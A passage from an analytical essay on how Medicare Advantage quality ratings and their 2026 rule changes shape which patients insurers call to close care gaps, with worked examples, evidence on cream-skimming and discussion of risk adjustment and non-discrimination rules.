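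The gap between white and Black heart attack patients shrank from 3.0 percentage points to 0.5 in the Premier hospitals, and by less in the other hospitals. Death rates from heart failure fell more for Black patients relative to white patients in the Premier hospitals than elsewhere. So the bonuses didn't lead hospitals to neglect Black patients, at least on these measures.

This result counts against the idea that performance pay must widen disparities, but it may not apply to outreach. White heart attack patients were already getting 91% of recommended care in 2004, so the gap was bound to narrow as everyone approached 100%. More importantly, heart attack patients are already in hospital, and giving aspirin takes a nurse about as long for one patient as for another. Staff are most tempted to favour easy patients when some people take far longer to help, as the driver does. Epstein and colleagues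 also acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether the payments had reduced access to hospital.

A trial in Veterans Affairs clinics, which randomly assigned financial incentives for treating high blood pressure, has the strongest design in this literature. The University of Minnesota bibliography summarises an analysis of the trial's Black patients by Petersen and colleagues. Among doctors with incentives, the share of these patients who met blood pressure goals or got an appropriate response to uncontrolled blood pressure rose by 6.3% relative to the control group. The researchers found no differences in how often patients changed doctors, how often they came in or how quickly each doctor's list of patients turned over.

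Visit frequency is a reasonable measure of effort, so this trial tested for neglect as well as for dropped patients. But the doctors earned an average of only $2,744 over 20 months, and their patients were already attending clinics. A patient nobody had seen for two years would probably not have appeared in the data.

### Practices that lose money because their patients are poor

Payment for measured quality can also do harm when nobody selects patients. In the worked example, calls to group C added twice as many closures as calls to group A, although far fewer calls to group C were followed by a closure. If one practice had only group A patients and another had only group C patients, an insurer that paid bonuses for high closure rates would reward the practice whose calls achieved less.

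Medicare's Value Modifier adjusted payments to physician practices between 2015 and 2018 according to their quality and costs. Lena Chen and colleagues reported in 2017 that practices with more socially disadvantaged patients had lower measured quality in the program's first year. In 2018 Roberts, Zaslavsky and McWilliams compared practices on either side of the size limits that decided which incentives applied. They found no sign that the incentives had improved performance. When they adjusted for more of the differences between patients, the performance gaps between practices with high-risk and low-risk patients narrowed considerably. Medicare had therefore been moving money between practices partly because of differences in their patients.

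*Hospital value-based payment programs and disparity in the United States* reviews three Medicare payment schemes for hospitals and finds that most studies point to wider disparities, while a few found little or no worsening.

This harm differs from cream-skimming because the practice may be treating every patient as well as it can. Fixing its call list wouldn't help, since it could call only the people who would gain most and still lose its bonus. But the two problems can worsen each other. A practice that loses income because its patients are hard to reach has less money to pay someone to find them, and more reason to close whichever gaps are easiest.

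### What a predictive model could change

In these studies, the choices were mostly made by doctors, teachers and caseworkers, who usually knew the person they were choosing. That may have limited how much they selected. Roland and Dudley describe experiments in which people traded their own income against a benefit to patients. Practising doctors pursued income much less than students did, even though they were offered four times as much. The doctors may only have wanted to look good to the researchers, but the Scottish practices that treated more patients than they were paid for suggest that at least some of this restraint is real.

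With a ranked list, an analyst who has never met the driver makes much of the choice about whom to contact. The analyst may be just as conscientious as her doctor, but sees only a score and a column of gap closures. The caller might have felt uneasy about giving up on her, but never learns she was on the list because the day's calls ended 800 places above her.

An insurer using a model can also respond much faster than a medical practice. A Scottish practice learned after a full year that it had missed a threshold and could change its behaviour the next year, whereas an insurer can score its members again whenever new claims arrive. In November, it could identify every patient who is a few missed days away from failing the adherence measure. No doctor could do this from memory for 10,000 people.

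Using one model at scale could make patient selection worse or make it easier to correct. In England, a few practices excluded many patients while most excluded few, so a patient's chance of being excluded depended on where she was registered. An insurer that uses one model for all its contracts applies the same rule to everyone. If the model ranks people without recent visits last, it does so in every clinic, and there are no clinics with more generous rules to offset the effect. But a single correction, such as reserving calls for those people, would also reach every clinic.

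The most useful change may be that a model leaves a written ranking of patients. Chen and colleagues had to infer Taiwanese doctors' preferences from which patients were enrolled in the scheme. If an insurer keeps its scores and call logs, an auditor can see whom it ranked last and whether anyone called them. That would make reduced effort easier to detect than before, provided that the insurer saves each version of the list instead of overwriting it every night.

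None of this evidence measures how much selection a model would add. The fall in severe clients in Maine came from decisions about whom to admit, and the one in nine Scottish exclusions came from doctors removing patients from their own denominators. An insurer could adapt the Scottish test to its own calls. It would compare contracts that finished last year just below four stars with contracts well above, and check whether a smaller share of this year's calls in the first group went to members who hadn't seen a doctor for two years. If it had introduced its model in some contracts before others, it could also check whether that difference grew once the model was in use.

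## How changes to the rating rules alter the incentive

An insurer chooses which members to call, but CMS decides how much each closed gap adds to the insurer's rating. In 2026 CMS cancelled a planned reward for good results among low-income and disabled members, then proposed to drop more than half of the remaining measures. A reward of this kind might give a plan a reason to seek out low-income or disabled members it would otherwise skip. It might instead only compensate plans that enrol many of these members, without changing whom each plan calls.

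These were the main changes as of December 2026:

| Change | Status | First ratings affected |
|---|---|---|
| Equity reward cancelled, older reward factor kept | Final | 2027 |
| 11 measures removed | Final | 2028 for some, 2029 for most |
| Adherence measures adjusted for social circumstances | Final | 2028 |
| Depression screening measure added | Final | 2029 |
| Measures cut to 15 | Proposed | 2030 |
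| Reward factor removed | Proposed | To follow the final rule |
| Diamond Ratings in 12 states | Proposed | Model would start in January 2029 |

The April 2026 rule took effect on 1 June, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes CY 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rule* (2026). The proposal of 20 November has no legal force yet, and CMS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

### The equity reward

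CMS first called the reward the Health Equity Index, then renamed it Excellent Health Outcomes for All in April 2025. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *CMS rebrands Medicare Advantage health equity program*, it covered people with both Medicare and Medicaid, people receiving the low-income subsidy (federal help with drug costs) and disabled people. CMS planned to replace the older reward factor with it in the 2027 ratings.

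Under the formula that CMS adopted in 2023, it would have taken each contract's results on each measure for these members alone, pooled over two years. It would then have ranked the contracts and given 1 point to those in the top third, 0 to the middle third and −1 to the bottom third. The index was the average of a contract's points, weighted by the importance of each measure, so it ran from −1 to 1. The amount added to the contract's overall rating was

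reward = m × index, if the index is above zero, and otherwise nothing.

The multiplier m was 0.4 for contracts whose share of low-income and disabled members was at or above the median, 0.2 for those between half the median and the median, and zero for the rest. A contract in the first group with an index of 0.5 would have gained 0.2 stars, which could have lifted its rating from 3.6 (rounded to 3.5 stars) to 3.8 (rounded to 4 stars).

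A hypothetical contract shows how this could have changed a call list. It has 10,000 people in the colorectal screening measure, 4,000 of them low-income or disabled, and its measures have a combined weight of 50. Moving from the middle third to the top third on colorectal screening would raise its index by 1/50 and its reward by 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 of a star. If that required raising the screening rate among low-income or disabled members by 5 percentage points, the plan would need to screen 200 more of them a year. Going from three stars to four on the ordinary measure would add 0.02 of a star to the overall rating but require screening 1,000 more people. That works out to 0.00004 of a star per person through the index and 0.00002 through the ordinary measure. Screening a low-income or disabled member counts toward both, so it would add three times as much to the rating as screening anyone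 else.

In the worked example, calling group C made sense for a plan only if a closure there paid about 1.9 times as much as one in group B. A factor of three would have been enough if everybody in C counted towards the index and nobody in B did. In practice, each group would contain some of both. Multiplying the effect of contact by three for members who count gives these values for a call:

| Group | Counts towards the index | Doesn't count |
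|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.24 | 0.08 |

A plan that knew these numbers would call the low-income and disabled patients in B first, and those in C second. The reward would have moved some hard-to-reach patients ahead of easier ones, but the plan could still have picked the easier patients within the favoured group. A plan that still sorted by likelihood of closure would have spent its extra effort on low-income patients who would have come in anyway.

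Whether the driver would have gained depends on her circumstances. She would count if she receives the subsidy or first qualified for Medicare through disability. If she joined at 65 with a pension just above the income limit, she would be in the bottom right of the table.

The equity reward therefore did more than compensate contracts for having many low-income members, because a contract with bad results for those members would have earned nothing. But the multiplier depended on enrolment, so a contract with very few low-income members couldn't earn the reward however well it cared for them, which is a fair objection to the design.

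### Why CMS cancelled it

CMS proposed cancelling the equity reward in *Contract Year 2027 Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage Program* (2025) and finalized the cancellation in April 2026. CMS describes the reward as an incentive to do better for "a subset of enrollees", and prefers the historical reward factor because it encourages consistently high performance for all enrollees.

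The historical factor adds 0.1 to 0.4 to a contract's rating. CMS calculates the average and variance of the contract's stars across its measures. A contract whose average is in the top 15% gets 0.4 if its variance is low and 0.3 if it is medium. A contract between the 65th and 85th percentiles gets 0.2 or 0.1 for the same variance levels.

The reward factor makes improving a plan's weakest measure more valuable, since doing so both raises the average and reduces the variance. A plan with two stars on colorectal screening and four on everything else has an extra reason to make screening calls. But the factor rewards consistency across measures, not across people. Suppose two plans each close 75% of the gaps on ten measures. One misses the same quarter of its members every time, and the other misses different people on each measure. Their stars vary equally little, so CMS would give both the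 same reward. The formula therefore can't establish that a plan performs well "for all enrollees."

The argument for keeping the equity reward is that it would have tied part of the overall rating to results among the members plans have the most reason to neglect. McDermott+'s *The final course for 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D policies* adds that the choice mattered a good deal to plans that had been benefiting from the existing factor. Those plans would have lost that reward, and some would have had too few low-income members to earn the new one.

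Insurers as a whole gained from the decision. Axios' *Trump admin proposes Medicare Advantage ratings overhaul* (2025) and PQA report that CMS expected ratings to fall when it removed measures on which most plans did very well, and to rise when it cancelled the equity reward. According to Crowell & Moring, CMS estimated that under the proposed version 13% of contracts would gain half a star and 25% would lose half a star, while 5% would gain bonus payments and 4% would lose them. Holland & Knight (2026) puts the cost of the final changes at about $18.6 billion over ten years. *CMS finalizes Medicare Advantage star ratings overhaul* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) describes the result as a return to an older and more generous bonus system.

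The 2027 ratings would have based the reward on care given in 2024 and 2025, but CMS cancelled it after both years had ended. A plan that had hired people to find its low-income members still got credit in the ordinary measures for the care gaps it closed, but not the promised extra credit. Insurers may be slower to spend money pursuing the next similar incentive.

### Other changes in the April rule

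Most of the 11 measures that CMS removed cover administration or areas where plans perform too similarly for the scores to help people choose a plan. But two of the removals are relevant to hard-to-reach patients, and both take effect with the 2028 ratings.

Removing the measure of statin therapy for people with cardiovascular disease leaves a plan with less to gain from persuading someone with heart disease to start a statin. A patient could count as a success on that measure by filling a single suitable prescription, which isn't enough to enter the adherence measure. The plan can still gain from keeping patients on a statin.

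The other measure checks whether plans' call centres provide interpreters and a text service for deaf callers. CMS reasonably argues that a measure on which nearly every plan does well can't distinguish good plans from bad. But plans may do well partly because the score counts towards their rating, and they could let the service slip once it no longer does. That would matter most to members who can't use a phone call in English.

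CMS also ended the requirement that insurers' quality improvement programmes include work to reduce health disparities. The requirement attached no payment to closing any particular gap, but staff who wanted to reserve calls for neglected members could cite it. The same regulation removed a yearly equity analysis by the committees that oversee insurers' approval of treatment. Those analyses dealt with refusals of care, so they would probably have revealed little about people who never asked for care.

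### Fifteen measures and no cancer screening

The November proposal would remove another 19 measures, starting with the 2030 ratings, which will be based on care given in 2028. The 15 that would remain, according to McDermott Will & Schulte, include the three adherence measures, control of blood sugar and blood pressure, hospital readmissions, follow-up after some emergency visits, and members' reports of their own health and access to care. Neither colorectal nor breast cancer screening is among them.

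If CMS adopts this list, a plan would gain no stars for getting either the driver or the man with the quarterly appointments screened in 2028 or later. The change would end cream-skimming for cancer screening in the ratings, because the ratings would no longer reward screening anyone. Insurers might still make some of these calls, because HEDIS compares plans on screening outside the Star Ratings and other contracts may pay for it.

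CMS's reason is that process measures record whether a task was completed and may not reflect the quality of care. Some health plans share this view. Healthcare Dive quotes the head of ACHP, a trade group for health plans, welcoming the earlier removal of "outdated process measures" as a way to focus on outcomes. For screening, though, the outcome is too rare and takes too long to appear for plans to be rated on it instead. Even if missed screening caused all the extra breast cancer deaths in the Stockholm study, that would be about one death a year for every 10,000 women who did not attend.

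Removing the screening measures would also change who is visible in the ratings. A screening measure counts nearly every member of the right age, including people who never see a doctor. Most of the clinical measures on the new list count only people who are already receiving care:

- the adherence measures require two fills of a prescription;
- the blood pressure measure requires two visits with a diagnosis of high blood pressure;
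- the readmission and follow-up measures require a hospital stay or an emergency visit.

Someone who has not seen a doctor for two years and takes no medicines would count toward the ratings only if a survey sampled her, so the plan would have no gap to close for her, whether easy or hard.

Adherence would matter more because its three measures would be among 15 instead of as many as 43, before any weighting. A plan would have more reason to phone patients just under the 80% line. The list also omits the separate measure of statin use among people with diabetes, so a diabetic patient who filled a statin prescription once and stopped would no longer count in any statin measure.

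The rules have been changing too quickly for plans to build services around them. Mondaq's *CMS CY 2027 Advance Notice Includes Flat Rate Increase And Modified Methodologies* lists the updated colorectal measure as one of four additions to the 2027 ratings, but the measure would last for only three years of ratings. CMS (2026) kept the diabetes eye exam in April after hearing from commenters, and it is missing from the November list. So is the depression measure, which would count in the 2029 ratings and then be dropped. A year before the November proposal, RISE Health's *Star rating changes take center stage* reported that CMS wanted plans to focus more on outcomes and preventive care. Tracing people whose phone numbers no longer work takes time to organise, and a plan has little reason to start if the measure may be gone before the work produces results.

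### Smaller bonuses

CMS estimates that the November changes, together with those already final, would lower the ratings of 58% of Medicare Advantage contracts with drug coverage. About 20% of Medicare Advantage contracts would lose their bonus payments. *CMS proposes $100B cut to Medicare Advantage star ratings pay* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) puts the total reduction at more than $100 billion over a decade. Reuters' *Les assureurs santé américains reculent* reports CMS estimates of about $11.5 billion in 2031 and $18.9 billion in 2037.

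Part of this comes from removing the reward factor, which CMS had chosen over the equity reward seven months earlier. CMS now considers the factor arguably unnecessary because contracts perform better and more consistently than before, and the improvement measures and bonuses already give plans enough reason to aim for high performance.

A smaller bonus weakens the incentive to favour easy patients, but it also leaves less money for reaching the harder ones. An analyst quoted by Reuters expects insurers to protect their margins by cutting extra benefits or charging members more. Lower ratings would also leave many contracts just under four stars. Like the Scottish practices that had missed a threshold, those contracts would have the most to gain from raising their scores. In the states that keep Star Ratings, some plans may therefore concentrate even more on the patients who are easiest to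 count towards the ratings.

### Whether Diamond Ratings would weaken the cut points

Diamond Ratings would replace stars in a mandatory test from 2029 to 2038 in 12 states that CMS has yet to name. CMS would rate each parent company within a state, and would compare plans for people who have both Medicare and Medicaid only with other such plans. Each measure could have up to 40 cut points instead of four, and the overall rating would move in tenths of a point. The federal payment benchmark would increase by 0% to 5%, in proportion to performance. Most contracts now get either no increase or the full 5%.

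Mullen and colleagues' formula, r × f(q − T), gives the value of a small improvement when there is a single threshold T. If there are many thresholds a distance d apart, each worth r, the plan adds up the terms:

r × f(q − T1) + r × f(q − T2) + … ≈ r/d.

The sum is about the same everywhere between the lowest and highest thresholds, as long as d is small compared with the effect of chance on the measured rate. For statin adherence, the current star cut points run from 84% to 93%. Forty cut points spaced evenly over that range would be about 0.23 percentage points apart, or 23 people in a contract with 10,000 in the measure. Going from three stars to four now takes 200 people. Chance moves a rate of 90% among 10,000 people by about 0.3 points, so the approximation holds reasonably well.

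Finer scoring would therefore make any one cut point matter much less. A plan that stopped after closing the last 100 gaps it needed would lose income, because the next closure would pay about as much as the one before, so it might work further down its list. Reserving calls would also become less risky. Under Diamond Ratings, the 7 closures lost by reserving calls in the worked example would mean a small loss that the plan could estimate in advance, instead of a risk of missing the cut point.

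The order of the list would stay the same, though. Each closure would count equally, so a plan would still start with the patients who take the least work per closure. A company rated on its results across a whole state could also get enough closures in the suburbs and do no outreach in a poor district, since the rating would average the two.

The change also would not affect the 80% threshold, which CMS applies to each patient before calculating any plan's rate. Suppose one call would raise a patient's share of days covered from 75% to 81%, adding 22 days of tablets in a year, and another would raise a different patient's share from 20% to 50%, adding 110 days. Under either stars or diamonds, the plan gets credit only for the first patient.

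To change that, CMS would have to score the average PDC instead of the share of patients above 80%. The second call would then be worth five times as much as the first. That might overvalue the second call, because most of the benefit in the Italian study of blood pressure drugs appeared above 75%. Partial credit that grew faster as patients approached full adherence would fit those results better, though they come from a single observational study. Neither 2026 rule appears to include anything like this.

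Comparing plans for people with both Medicare and Medicaid only with each other would mainly compensate those plans. A plan would no longer lose money because a rival enrolls richer members, but closing its hardest gap would still be worth no more relative to closing its easiest. State Medicaid agencies could also take these plans out of the test. Another part of the model would address cost by letting insurers offer members on the low-income subsidy extra benefits that they can now offer only to people with certain chronic conditions. If a plan used these benefits to pay for help with transport, some patients whose gaps are hard to close would become cheaper to help, which could move them up a list that takes costs into account.

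The test could at least produce evidence if insurers kept their call logs. Researchers could then compare how the share of calls going to members with no recent visits changed after 2029 in the 12 states and elsewhere. The comparison would be much stronger if CMS chose the states at random.

The November rule also asks for comments on letting insurers automatically enrol their existing customers in their own Medicare plans when those people become eligible, unless they opt out. National Law Review's *Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Proposes Return of Automatic Medicare Advantage Enrollment* explains that CMS cites the carry-over of records as one benefit. This would prevent some false gaps, such as those that appear when a new insurer can't see a colonoscopy done at 62. It would also let an insurer see years of claims before deciding whom to enrol, and CMS is considering limits on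 using claims or risk scores for that purpose. Those limits would address the oldest kind of cream-skimming, refusing to enrol difficult people, but wouldn't affect whom the plan calls after enrolment.

### Adjusting scores for patients' circumstances

Starting with the 2028 ratings, CMS will adjust the three adherence measures for members' age, sex, low income and disability. This adjustment is a different remedy from the equity reward, and it has little effect on a call list.

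Such an adjustment commonly compares the number of adherent patients a plan has, O, with the number expected given its mix of members, E. The adjusted rate is O/E multiplied by the national average. If a call makes one more patient adherent, O rises by 1 and the ratio rises by 1/E, so the plan gets the same credit for a low-income patient with three missed refills as for a well-off patient who forgot one.

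Adjusting the ratings changes each plan's starting point. Suppose two plans have 10,000 patients each, with 8,500 expected to be adherent in the first and 9,000 in the second. If each has exactly the expected number, they get the same adjusted score, although the first has 500 fewer adherent patients. This removes a penalty for enrolling poorer people, which was the fault in the Value Modifier, and gives insurers less reason to avoid them. That alone makes the adjustment worthwhile. But it also treats lower adherence among poor patients as normal, so a plan that neglects them may look average.

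### Publishing results by group

The National Committee for Quality Assurance began asking plans to report some HEDIS results by race and ethnicity for care given in 2022, and colorectal screening was among the first measures. These figures can reveal gaps that are not visible in an overall rate. But they don't change a plan's income, and race is an imperfect guide to who is hard to reach, as the South Carolina mammogram study showed. A plan could have equal rates for every racial group while leaving out the people in each group who lack working phones.

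Figures for small groups are also noisy. If 200 members of a group are due for screening and 60% get it, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so only a large gap would be distinguishable from chance.

Splitting the measure by recent contact would address the problem more directly. Suppose that 8,000 of a plan's 10,000 eligible members saw a doctor in the two years before the measurement year and 2,000 didn't. If CMS scored the two groups separately and gave each rate equal weight, one more closure would add 1/16,000 to the combined score in the first group and 1/4,000 in the second. A closure in the second group would therefore be worth four times as much, well above the ratio of 1.9 in the worked example. Unlike the adjustment for social circumstances, this split would reward plans for reaching people.

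CMS would have to set the groups before the year began, or a plan could move someone into the easier group with a brief video visit. Plans would also look for the easiest people among the 2,000, such as those who had already been screened under another insurer and for whom the plan needed only a record. Even so, the driver would be in the group that brought the plan a larger reward, whatever her income.

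### Non-discrimination duties

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services added a rule on patient care decision support tools (45 CFR 92.210). As issued, the rule required insurers and providers, from May 2025, to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of those characteristics and to reduce the risk of discrimination from their use. The government has since withdrawn equity requirements elsewhere in Medicare, so insurers should check the rule's current text.

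CitiusTech's model uses age and gender, which are the kind of inputs the rule describes. A call list may not count as a decision support tool under the rule, because the definition covers tools that support clinical decisions. A list that determines who is offered a cancer screening seems close to such a tool, but an insurer could reply that it only determines who gets a phone call.

If the rule does apply, it gives an insurer a reason to check its ranking for differences between protected groups. It doesn't make closing any care gap more valuable. Being poor or hard to reach is not a protected characteristic, but disability is. Women in the parts of South Carolina with the most disability were more likely to miss their mammogram, so a model that put likely attenders first could push disabled people down the list even if disability wasn't among its inputs. In that case, the rule's general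 ban on discrimination might matter more than its requirement to inspect inputs.
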